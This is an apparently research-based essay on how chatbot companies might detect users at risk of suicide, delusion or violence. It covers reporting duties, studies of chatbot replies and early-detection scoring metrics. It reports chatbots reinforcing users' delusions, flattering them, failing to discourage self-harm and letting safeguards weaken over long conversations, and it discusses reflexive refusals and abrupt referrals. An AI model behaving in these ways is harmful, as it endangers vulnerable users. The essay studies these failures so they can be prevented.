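Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, believes the police should decide which threats are credible. He told the New York Times that chatbot companies should have to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may involve crime. He thinks a conversation is easier to judge than a search query because it contains much more context. He also suspects that OpenAI is reluctant to report because the transcripts may show its product helping the user.

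Lior supports a narrower legal duty, modeled on the one for therapists. She argues that users of general-purpose chatbots have weaker claims to confidentiality than patients, which makes disclosure easier to justify. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* also favors a narrow duty, which would apply only after an AI system flags a user and people review the case. The New Republic objects that OpenAI set its own threshold, with no legal duty to report violence and little outside oversight.

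Families make a similar argument about suicide. Speaking to CrisisTalk, Laura Reiley, whose daughter Sophie took her own life, asked whether ChatGPT should have reported the danger to someone who could intervene.

Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, opposes mandatory reports. If the law made companies search on behalf of the police, courts might treat them as agents of the government and their investigations as unconstitutional searches. Evidence against real attackers could then become unusable. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that the reports could overwhelm the police. Experience with banks supports his concern, since US financial institutions file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year.

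Even a very accurate process would produce many wrong referrals at this scale. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's billion weekly users is planning serious violence, and that detection and review together catch 80% of them but wrongly refer one in 100,000 other users. The company would refer 800 people who were planning violence and 10,000 who were not. Some of the 10,000 would be novelists or researchers testing the chatbot, and others would be people who were briefly angry. OpenAI has said it worries about the distress a police interview can cause someone who did nothing wrong.

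The harm from a police visit can be much worse than distress. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem with 988* (2024), which draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews, discusses police violence and forced psychiatric treatment in connection with crisis hotlines. Trans Lifeline runs its own hotline and campaigns on this issue, and its survey can't show how common these experiences are. But these experiences are a reason to set a higher threshold for sending police to a suicidal user than for alerting a friend, and to send a mental health team instead of police where one exists.

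Privacy is a separate objection, because monitoring affects every user, including those who never trigger an alarm. Detecting suicide risk means making inferences about a person's health, and Hanson notes that laws in Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of such inferences. Lior adds that a broad duty could encourage companies to monitor their users more closely, or to stop monitoring so that they have nothing to report. She expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense.

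Hardly anyone on either side wants OpenAI to ignore a detailed plan to attack a school or to report every violent fantasy. The two sides disagree about who should judge the cases in between. Marple's proposal would give the police information that OpenAI doesn't have the context to interpret, but it would also send them thousands of private conversations. As a compromise, OpenAI could send a short summary without a name to a specialist outside the police, who would ask for the user's identity only if the case seemed serious. The specialist would lack the context that police records provide, but the decision would no longer rest with a company that has an interest in the outcome.

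### What "imminent" leaves out

The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarizes a rule for threats of violence proposed by New York University's Center on Tech Policy. Companies would refer a user to the authorities after human review if a threat of serious violence was credible, specific and imminent. Below that level, they would decide for themselves how to handle worrying content that is not clearly illegal. The 988 line could support users whose threats arise from a crisis. Companies would have to publish and follow an escalation policy, and they would be judged legally by whether they followed it in good faith. They would have no general duty to monitor users.

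Credibility concerns how likely the violence is. A specific threat gives the police someone to protect or a place to go. Imminence limits referrals to cases where there is no time for a milder response. Together, the three conditions would keep most false alarms away from the police, and publishing the policy would answer part of the complaint about private thresholds.

But the proposal would probably not have required a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI's leaders concluded that the planning was neither credible nor imminent, so the company would still have made the decision itself, as it did in 2025. If "imminent" means within days, they were right about the timing, because the attack came eight months later.

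A danger that builds slowly may never look imminent. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of attacking someone in any given month. The chance for the coming week is only about 1.2%, so a reviewer who asks each week whether an attack is imminent will answer no each time, even though the chance over eight months is 34%.

A low chance of immediate harm justifies gathering more evidence only while someone is still monitoring the user. Once OpenAI had banned the account, it could expect no more messages, so waiting had no further value. It should then have compared a referral with doing nothing more, using the ordinary action threshold. A company that closes an account because of violence should therefore decide at the same time whether to make a referral, without requiring that the harm be imminent.

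OpenAI's revised criteria partly do this. They keep the word "imminent" but no longer require the user to have mentioned a time, so reviewers must infer the timing from other signs. This lets reviewers refer someone like Van Rootselaar, but it also makes the standard harder for outsiders to check. A clearer rule would replace "imminent" with a stated period, for example by requiring a serious risk of violence within the next six months if nobody intervenes.

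A longer period would include more people who will never hurt anyone, so the first response should be milder than a police visit. Some schools and police forces have threat assessment teams, in which mental health professionals and police officers together assess how serious a threat is and what would help the person. With months to spare, such a team could talk to the family and check whether the person has access to weapons before anyone considered an arrest. An emergency call would still be the right response to a user who seems about to act.

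## How replies and interventions change the evidence

Wald and Page designed their tests for observers who do not affect what they observe. Testing one light bulb doesn't change the next. A chatbot, however, writes half the conversation the system monitors. Its replies influence what the user writes next and may make the user safer or less safe.

Bayes' rule still works when the chatbot's replies influence what the user writes, as long as each likelihood ratio takes the preceding reply into account. Suppose that 40% of users in danger and 4% of other users mention hopelessness without prompting, which gives a ratio of 10. If the chatbot has just asked whether they feel hopeless, 80% of users in danger and 20% of others might say yes, which gives a ratio of 4. A system that used 10 in both cases would overestimate the danger when a user said yes to the question.

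Replies that change the danger itself are harder to allow for. Shiryaev's model gives every user the same small chance of becoming unsafe before each message, but that chance may depend on what the chatbot writes. Suppose it is 1 in 20,000 with level-headed replies and 1 in 2,000 with replies that encourage a false belief. Over 200 messages, about 1% of users would become unsafe with level-headed replies and 9.5% with encouraging ones. Better replies would prevent these extra cases, which a detector can respond to only after they arise.

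### Nine chatbots and 30 simulated users

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of harm in simulated conversations. Their method, SIM-VAIL, searches for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which replies that would be kind or harmless for most people make a particular user's problem worse. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel better after reassurance and then need more of it.

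Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users who each had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or relying on the chatbot emotionally. It played each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior.

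The scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. The models gave less concerning replies to simulated healthy adults with the same aims. Grok 4 had the highest average score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Claude models also played the users and did the scoring, the researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's score in the main test. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. All the companies have since released newer models.

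Twenty-seven clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges and judged 80% of the simulated users' messages at least broadly plausible. Their ratings of the replies correlated only moderately with the automated scores (0.49), but different clinicians' ratings of the same replies correlated even less with each other (0.41).

The rise over turns is less certain than it looks from the statistics. A conversation stopped early if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed, and the original analysis repeated the last score for the missing turns. In the published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer pointed out that this could hide a recovery. A chatbot that failed at turn five would count as failing through turn ten, even if it would have done better by turn seven. The reviewer accepted the revised paper, but its test of the rise still appears to include filled-in turns, because it uses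 more observations than the 6,329 turns that took place.

The same reviewer objected that rising scores don't prove there is a loop, since a chatbot might get worse whatever the user wrote. Weilnhammer and colleagues added two experiments, each starting from the first reply to score at least 7 in a conversation. In one, they made the user's preceding message calmer, and the chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. In the other, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one. The chatbot's later replies improved too, though by less, and the improvement lasted for all five turns they tested.

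One bad reply makes later bad replies more likely. The experiments can't show whether a bad reply also endangers the user, because the user was a language model told to provoke a failure, and the scores measured only the chatbot's behavior.

### Evidence from real conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The study used existing chats because it would be unethical to give people months of encouraging replies to see who became delusional. A language model labeled the messages that endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each of these messages raised the odds of later ones, from the user or the chatbot, and how quickly the effect faded.

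Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was stronger than the users' effect on the chatbot. The strongest influence overall was the chatbot's effect on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. They raised the odds that the user's next message would be delusional by nearly half.

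A version of the model in which the chatbot had no effect on the user fitted the data much worse. We would expect this if chatbots feed delusions, but it isn't proof. A chatbot may have picked up on hints that the labels missed, and its messages would then predict the user's next ones without causing them. The 19 people had donated their transcripts to a study of chatbot harms, so the results may not apply to other users.

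In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to test whether a chatbot could limit the growth of delusion-related language by adjusting its replies to the current level of that language. They built some users from the Reddit posts of people who often described experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices, and others from posts about subjects like cooking and engineering. Over 34 turns, delusion-related language increased in the first group and stayed level or declined in the second. The increase was much smaller when the chatbot adjusted its replies. However, GPT-5-nano wrote each user's messages from only five old posts, so some of the increase may come from two language models replying to each other.

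### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly offer a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. If the danger to the user also grows over a conversation, the safeguards are least reliable when the danger is greatest.

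That October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. According to Morrin, the test ran to 40 turns, while harmful conversations can continue for hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 had months of conversations with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries and further training.

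Morrin argues that most safety tests have a similar weakness, because they score the final reply in a short scripted conversation. They therefore miss gradual changes, such as a user's growing certainty or withdrawal from other people. A user can get worse without the chatbot ever giving an obviously unsafe reply. Morrin recommends scoring whole conversations turn by turn and checking short tests against much longer ones. Morrin also recommends asking participants afterwards how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how they slept.

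*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on excerpts from the real conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions. Each chatbot received the transcript up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with excerpts of up to 20 messages, and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added. Some conversations had fewer than 350 earlier messages, so the two figures cover somewhat different cases. But a separate analysis, which accounted for the chatbot's earlier behavior, found that each extra 100 messages made replies about 4 percentage points less likely to discourage harm.

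Newer models do better, though how much better is unclear. GPT-5.4 promoted delusions in 15.6% of the cases tested, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. But Moore and colleagues had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of those original replies, was tested again, it promoted delusions in 50.3% of cases. So about half of the apparent improvement may come from the choice of excerpts, or from features of ChatGPT that the test left out, such as memory.

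*Lost in Delusion* (2026) suggests that a chatbot's earlier replies can weaken its safeguards. In simulated conversations about delusions, chatbots made fewer safety interventions after accepting the user's premise several times in a row. In conversations about distress without delusions, they made slightly more interventions after such streaks. A chatbot that has agreed that a user's neighbors are spying on them would have to contradict itself to suggest that the user needs help.

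### Changing the replies before alerting anyone

If the replies are increasing the danger, the first remedy is to change them, which requires far less certainty than alerting a relative. If a more level-headed reply is just as useful to a safe user, a false alarm does no harm, so the threshold for acting is zero. The developer should then improve the replies for everyone, without estimating anyone's danger.

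Some changes make replies worse for safe users. A novelist, for instance, may dislike reminders that a character's beliefs are false. If the harm to a safe user is 1/999 of the benefit to someone in danger, the threshold for intervening is 0.1%, which is the base rate in the invented example.

The developer can also monitor the chatbot's replies directly. It can't observe the user's danger, but it can check the transcript for replies that encourage a false belief. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Allan Brooks during his delusions. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest using classifiers to detect early escalation and edit a reply before the user sees it.

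Switching to a safer model, as OpenAI does for some sensitive conversations, may not be enough, because the old model's replies remain in the conversation the new model continues. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether they avoid giving one. A developer could also try giving the new model a short factual summary instead of the full transcript.

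Safer replies don't have to be cold or argumentative. A reviewer of the SIM-VAIL paper wrote in the *Peer Review File* that validating emotions is fundamental to good therapy for psychosis, and that the problem begins when validation extends to the delusional belief. Mehta and colleagues add that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is frightened without agreeing with what they believe about their neighbors.

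Better replies are also not enough if the danger comes from somewhere else, such as a violent partner, or if the user is about to act. The system then needs to use the other interventions too.

### How people react to questions, referrals and reports

An intervention can stop a user from disclosing anything more, which is especially serious if they have told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

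Asking about suicide does not seem to put the idea in people's heads. In a trial that Madelyn Gould and colleagues published in 2005, a random half of 2,342 high school students in New York State answered survey questions about suicide. Two days later, they were no more distressed or suicidal than the rest. Students with depression or a past suicide attempt seemed, if anything, slightly better off after being asked. A school survey is different from a question in a private chat, but the result supports a low threshold for asking.

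People are less receptive to referrals. In 2019 Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock reported on users of Koko, a mental health app, whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 22% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app suggested. Common reasons for reluctance were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

Fear of being reported to someone else may keep more people from speaking openly than being asked a question or given a phone number does. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber studied 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% cited fear of practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalization. The law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh, quoted in Techdirt, believe that people speak more candidly to chatbots because the companies generally don't contact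 the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

The threshold formula leaves out this effect on other users. Suppose 1,000 users in danger would confide in a chatbot. Supportive replies alone would prevent serious harm to 50 of them, and alerts to relatives would prevent harm to another 30. If news of the alerts discouraged a quarter of the 1,000 from confiding, the total prevented would fall from 80 to 60, which is still better than the 50 without alerts. If it discouraged half of them, the total would fall to 40, and the company would do more good without the alerts. In this example, alerts would prevent more harm overall only if they discouraged fewer than 37.5% of these users.

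A system can mistake silence for recovery, just as it can misread a change of subject. If an unwelcome crisis message leads users in danger to hide their feelings, their ordinary messages afterward are weak evidence that they are safe. The developer therefore needs separate likelihood ratios for messages that follow an intervention.

Ending the conversation prevents the system from gathering more evidence about the user. Morrin compares it to a psychotherapist walking out when the discussion becomes difficult, and cites research linking premature endings in therapy to worse outcomes. Callers to crisis lines often improve during the call, so a sudden disconnection can interrupt that improvement. Morrin acknowledges that neither finding proves a chatbot's refusals do harm. Patients who are already getting worse may also be more likely to leave therapy.

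### Liability and abrupt referrals

Heavy liability could make these reactions more common. Techdirt predicts that companies will reflexively refer users to crisis lines, because they can't tell which conversations will end in harm but could be sued over any of them. Miers and Yeh warn that such referrals can cause shame or frustration, especially in people who already know about the crisis line. Users may then move to services with less oversight.

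Miers and Yeh propose a targeted liability shield modeled on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Before that law, a court ruling had exposed online services to more liability if they moderated posts than if they did nothing, which discouraged moderation. Miers and Yeh fear that chatbot companies will likewise avoid conversations about mental health instead of learning to handle them well. They cite a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, in which 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. These are self-reports, and they don't measure how many other users Replika harmed.

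Several readers objected in the comments. One wrote that a physical product that occasionally convinced people to kill themselves would quickly be taken off the market, no matter how useful others found it. The evidence about replies partly supports this objection. Lawsuits put pressure on companies to fix replies that reinforce a delusion, and a broad liability shield would remove that pressure. Section 230 is also an imperfect model, because it covers what users write, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product.

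Chatbots don't yet seem to refer people too often overall. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. Techdirt's prediction could still be right, since a chatbot could refer too often after mild remarks and too rarely after serious ones.

A narrower law could address both concerns by protecting a company whose chatbot reasonably kept talking or asked a question instead of ending the chat, while leaving the company liable for replies that encouraged the harm. Courts would sometimes struggle to tell supportive replies from harmful ones, because the two can look alike.

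### When success looks like a false alarm

If a system intervenes and no harm follows, the intervention may have worked, or the user may never have been in danger. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues described it in 2017 using bail as an example. A court can find out whether a defendant would commit a crime while awaiting trial only if the judge releases them.

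The problem can distort later thresholds. Suppose a classifier divides users by score into two groups of 1,000. Without help, 30% of users in danger would come to harm. The system intervenes only in the high-scoring group, where it prevents half the harm.

| | High scores | Low scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users in danger | 100 | 50 |
| Would come to harm without help | 30 | 15 |
| Actually come to harm | 15 | 15 |

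A developer who looked only at the last row would conclude that a high score means nothing. If the developer then stopped intervening, harm in the high-scoring group would double. A classifier trained on these outcomes would make the same mistake.

Relying on what users write afterwards causes other errors. Suppose that 40 of 100 flagged users are in danger, but half of those 40 leave when they see the crisis line. If reviewers count a flag as correct only when the user later confirms the danger, they will record 20 correct flags instead of 40. The developer may then raise a threshold that was already right. Counting silence as success is no better, because a message that scared every user out of mentioning suicide would get a perfect score.

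Some comparisons can reduce the problem without an experiment. Users just above a threshold are much like those just below it, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the intervention. Human reviewers also differ in how readily they approve an alert. If cases reach them roughly at random, the company can compare users handled by strict and lenient reviewers, much as Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges. This is especially useful for police referrals and alerts to relatives, which would be hard to justify assigning at random.

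### Randomizing mild responses

For milder interventions, a company could assign responses at random, as the Koko study did. All users in crisis could see the suggested services, and a randomly chosen group also went through a short automated exchange about what was stopping them from using those services. Among people who answered a follow-up several hours later, use of crisis services was 23% higher in the group that had the exchange. But only 41% answered, and the people who didn't may have fared differently.

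A chatbot company could compare asking a question first with offering a crisis line immediately, or test different wordings of the same offer. Users close to an action threshold are the best candidates for these tests because the expected benefit and harm of the stronger response are nearly equal for them, so neither group would be much worse off on average. The company could measure whether users kept talking, contacted anyone, or felt better the next day.

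The number of users needed depends on the outcome being measured. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the use of crisis services from 20% to 25%, the company would need about 1,100 people in each group. To detect a fall in suicide attempts from 0.2% to 0.16%, it would need about 176,000 in each group and a way to learn about attempts that happen outside the chat. Morrin proposes recruiting people who agree to share their transcripts and link them to their health records. Supervised experiments within this group could compare levels of flattery and ways of ending a conversation.

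Such experiments are ethical only if every version is acceptable care and clinicians don't know which is better. A user who states a plan to die should always get the strongest appropriate response. Consent is also difficult, because a consent form in the middle of a crisis could make the user stop disclosing. Koko faced heavy criticism in 2023 after its co-founder, Morris, announced that about 4,000 people had received support messages written with the help of GPT-3. A company could ask for consent when users open an account, although the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

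When a company has a model that may be safer, it can study the effect by releasing the model to randomly chosen users a few weeks before everyone else. Making replies more delusional to see what happens would be unethical. Even the early release is defensible only while the company is unsure whether the new model is better. An independent board should check the results as they arrive, using a sequential test that accounts for repeated checks, and end the comparison once the answer is clear.

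## Testing whether an intervention came at the right time

Accuracy measures how often a detector is right about a conversation, however long it takes. Suppose two detectors each flag the same 80 of 100 dangerous conversations and wrongly flag the same 10 harmless ones. The first usually flags a conversation at message 5 and the second at message 50. Their accuracy is the same, but only the first can help a user who logs off at message 30. A flag also counts as correct if it comes before the user has written anything worrying, as long as the conversation turns dangerous later.

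Researchers have designed scores that reward decisions for being both correct and early. Most of the work comes from eRisk, an annual competition that began in 2017. Systems process Reddit users' posts in chronological order, and the goal is to identify users with depression, an eating disorder or another problem as early as possible.

### ERDE and its cliff

The oldest of these scores is ERDE, short for early risk detection error. Thompson, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection*, give its general form, in which each user adds a penalty:

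| User | System's decision | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At risk | no alert | 1 |
| At risk | alert at message k | 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − θ)) |
| Not at risk | alert | c |
| Not at risk | no alert | 0 |

ERDE is the average penalty, so lower is better. θ sets when an alert becomes too late, and c is the penalty for a false alarm. In ERDE-50, θ is 50. The penalty for a correct alert is 0.007 at message 45, 0.5 at message 50 (half that of a miss), and 0.993 at message 55.

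The ERDE-50 penalty would be right if it equaled the chance that harm had already occurred by message k. That would require nearly all harm to occur within a few messages of the fiftieth, and hardly any real harm follows that pattern. A deadline the user has mentioned might produce such a sharp change, but it would not fall at message 50 for everyone. The table compares ERDE-50 with a steady danger that has a 2% chance of causing harm before each message.

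| Correct alert at message | ERDE-50 penalty | Chance that harm has already come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.000 | 15% |
| 45 | 0.007 | 60% |
| 50 | 0.500 | 64% |
| 55 | 0.993 | 67% |

If the danger is constant, waiting from message 8 to message 45 does far more damage than waiting from message 45 to message 55. But under ERDE-50, the first delay has almost no effect on the score, while the second turns a success into a failure. ERDE also measures delay from the user's first message, regardless of when the danger began. If a user becomes unsafe at message 60, a system that responds at message 61 gets almost the same penalty as one that never responds.

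The penalty for false alarms implies a threshold for acting. In the 2026 depression task, a false alarm had a penalty of 0.1296 and a miss had a penalty of 1. By the threshold formula, an alert is worthwhile when the probability of depression exceeds 0.1296 / 1.1296, or 11.5%. That threshold might suit a message to a friend, but a gentle question is justified at a much lower probability, and a police visit requires a much higher one.

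This choice can give very bad systems respectable scores. In the 2025 depression task, 102 of the 909 users were depressed. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that several systems flagged practically everyone within a post or two and scored 0.10 on ERDE-50. Another system caught only 1% of the depressed users and scored 0.11. The best score was 0.03. Flagging everyone and flagging almost no one scored nearly the same because the hidden threshold was close to the share of depressed users in the data.

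*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (Thompson and Errecalde, 2025) lists the results of the 2025 gambling task at MentalRiskES, a similar competition in Spanish. Of the 38 entries, the one with the best ERDE-5 had other scores identical to those of a system that flags every user.

### Latency-weighted F1 and detection lead

Since 2019, eRisk has also used a score that Farig Sadeque and colleagues proposed in 2018. It starts from precision, the share of alerts that are right, and recall, the share of at-risk users who get an alert. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Latency-weighted F1 then reduces F1 if the correct alerts come late:

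F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(k − 1)))

speed = 1 − median penalty of the correct alerts

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

An alert at the first message has no penalty, and the penalty rises smoothly after that. With p = 0.0078, the value eRisk uses, the penalty is 0.03 at message 8, 0.19 at message 50 and 0.5 at about message 142.

Parapar and colleagues prefer this score to ERDE partly because its penalty has no sudden jump and it is easier to interpret. But eRisk based its value of p on Reddit histories collected for the 2017 competition, and those histories are much longer than most chats. In a 20-message conversation, an alert on the last message would lose only 7% of its score. A chatbot developer who wanted the penalty to reach 50% by message 10 would need a p of about 0.12.

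Using the median also hides the slowest alerts. If 51 of 100 correct alerts come at the first message and the other 49 come after message 400, the speed is a perfect 1. Missed users don't affect the speed, so a system that catches only the most obvious cases can still get a very high speed score, although its F1 will be lower.

Another option is to measure the delay as a share of the conversation. Parapar and colleagues reject a version of ERDE that does this, because nobody knows in advance how long a user will keep writing. *TRACER* (2026), which predicts when a customer's request to an automated assistant will fail, avoids this problem by using the length only in training, when the conversations are complete. It gives correct warnings a larger reward when more of the conversation remains, because late warnings leave little time to act. But this reward is largest at the first message, when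 there may be no evidence yet.

Detection lead measures time backward from the harm:

lead = message at which harm came − message at which the alert came

SafeDream and Recast both report the average lead for conversations in which a chatbot eventually gives a harmful reply. Like speed, an average lead can mislead because it leaves out the cases in which no alert came. It is also measured in messages rather than time, and interventions take time. Three messages may take two minutes or three days, and an hour-long human review is useful only in the second case. A more informative figure is the share of all dangerous conversations in which the alert came early enough for the intervention to work.

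When a user is in danger, developers can rarely calculate how long before the harm an intervention came, because they seldom know when the harm occurred. They can still measure detection delay if clinicians mark when an intervention was first warranted.

### The 2026 depression task

In eRisk's 2026 depression task, systems read up to 500 Reddit discussions for each of 523 users, one discussion per round. Each discussion included what other people wrote. After every round, a system could either wait or issue an alert, which was final.

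*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes an entry that learned when to issue an alert. A classifier first estimated the probability that the user was depressed. A small neural network then assessed whether to alert based on five numbers: the current probability, its change since the last round, its highest value so far, the round number and how much the user had written. The system issued an alert only after the network's output had favored one for three rounds in a row, and never before round 5.

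In the version that also used other people's posts, four in five alerts were correct (a precision of 0.80), and about a third of the depressed users never got an alert (a recall of 0.65). The median correct alert came at round 8. The table compares this version with two of Chiu's others.

| | Fixed threshold | Learned stopping rule | Learned rule, with other people's posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
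| Precision | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Median alert | round 9 | round 8 | round 8 |
| ERDE-50 (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Latency-weighted F1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The first two columns use the same classifier inputs, so comparing them is the fairest test of the stopping rule. The learned rule does slightly better on ERDE-50, and the fixed threshold does slightly better on latency-weighted F1. The higher precision in the last column came from reading the other side of the discussion.

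Chiu trained the network on examples in which the right time to alert a depressed user was the first round where the classifier's probability passed 50%. Chiu used ERDE-50 only to decide when to stop training, despite presenting the network as the first in this task to optimize ERDE-50 directly. The network therefore learned largely to imitate a fixed threshold, which may explain why it performed so similarly to one.

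Thompson and colleagues similarly found that training a model to do well on ERDE-30, a timing score, improved its judgment of who was depressed but had little effect on the timing score itself. When the model had to read at least ten posts before an alert, its F1 for depression rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and its ERDE-30 improved by only 0.004. When it had to read at least five, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81 and ERDE-30 got worse by 0.010.

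Rounds vary in how much time they cover, so an alert at round 8 of 500 may not be as early as it sounds. The depressed users in the 2025 data took part in about 398 discussions each over an average of 1,695 days, or about one every four days. At that rate, eight discussions span about a month.

Some of the errors had nothing to do with timing. In Chiu's validation data on 179 users, nine people who were not depressed had scores above 0.90 throughout. They wrote empathetically about depression, drawing on other people's experiences or on their own past episodes. Their scores looked like those of depressed users, so waiting longer would not have helped. Chiu also describes three depressed users whose probability never rose above 0.30 in hundreds of rounds, so a system would miss them whether it decided early or late.

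Chiu tried to remove posts that did not resemble symptoms of depression, but this doubled ERDE-50 on the validation data, from 0.027 to 0.055. The filter made the empathetic users look even more depressed and discarded the ordinary posts in which some depressed users revealed how they felt. Unlike a system that can only read, a chatbot can ask someone who writes movingly about depression whether they are describing themselves.

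### Interviewing simulated patients

In the other 2026 depression task, systems interviewed 20 simulated patients, each a language model with its own depression profile, and estimated each patient's score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63. The systems could not ask about depression directly. Some of the measures used to grade them included a penalty that grew with each message and reached one half at 30 messages.

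Gong and Guecha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026*, built a system in which one language model asked the questions and another updated the estimates after each answer. The interview lasted at most 18 turns and could end sooner if, for example, the total had changed by less than two points over the last three. This rule is close to the principle that another question is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision, but a two-point change matters a great deal near the border between mild and moderate depression and very little elsewhere.

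| Team | Messages per interview | Average error in points | Right severity category | Same, after the length penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pjmathematician | 6.0 | 4.7 | 55% | 39% |
| Awakened | 5.3 | 7.5 | 50% | 34% |
| UNED-GELP | 10.7 | 6.5 | 45% | 32% |
| DS@GT (Gong and Guecha) | 11.5 | 5.9 | 55% | 25% |
| SINAI | 4.4 | 6.4 | 47% | 24% |

Gong and Guecha's best run chose the right severity category as often as pjmathematician's, but it asked about twice as many questions and scored much lower after the penalty. The message counts don't fully explain the penalties. SINAI asked the fewest questions and lost half its score, while UNED-GELP asked more than twice as many and lost less than a third. The counts may be averages over all of a team's runs, while the scores come from its best run.

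The count also leaves out most of the questioning. Gong and Guecha's cheaper configuration, which produced their best run, interviewed each simulated patient 20 times, for a total of about 230 messages per patient at 11.5 messages per interview. It then submitted the interviews closest to the consensus. The repetition helped because the simulated patients were inconsistent. One patient denied being hard on herself in one interview and said she was in another. A real user gets one conversation, so a fair test would score a single interview chosen in advance.

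A penalty for each message is still a sensible way to include the burden of questions, but it should depend on the question, since a kind one can help the user and an intrusive one can end the conversation. The task is also a poor guide for chatbots because it bans direct questions. Asking directly is often the best next step with a user who may be suicidal, and the task can't test whether a system would do it well.

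### Finding the right moment

All of these scores require labels showing which users are at risk, but measuring timing also requires a record of when the risk began. The labels in eRisk's depression task apply to each person's whole history, so an alert at round 8 counts as correct even if the user became depressed years later.

*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu et al., 2025) measured how much this matters for online grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. Its data included labels marking individual messages as safe or risky. Exchanging personal information counted as safe because it also happens in ordinary chats, while introducing sexual topics or trying to arrange a meeting counted as risky. In a grooming conversation, an alert was correct only if it fell on a risky message.

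| System | F1, judged by conversation | F1, judged by message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier detector (BERT-base) | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Model trained on message labels | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| SCoRL, the same model with further training on timing | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The earlier detector's score fell to a quarter because most of its alerts in grooming conversations came on harmless messages. The usual scoring had counted these lucky guesses as successes. The model without further training also scores better than SCoRL when scored by conversation, but far worse when scored by message.

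SCoRL's training rewarded correct alerts more, and penalized premature alerts more, the earlier they came. Staying silent throughout a normal conversation earned the maximum reward. In grooming conversations, 85.5% of its alerts fell on risky messages. Its published precision implies false alarms in about 56 of 11,733 normal conversations, or 0.5%. But those conversations averaged 36 messages, while the grooming conversations averaged 2,050, so a normal conversation as long as a typical grooming one would give SCoRL far more chances to raise a false alarm.

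Scoring by message is too strict about timing. Suppose the adult brings up sex in one message and writes "back in a minute" in the next. An alert on the second message counts as an error, although the evidence for it is already there. For most interventions, acting soon after the first risky message should count as correct, with a penalty for the delay.

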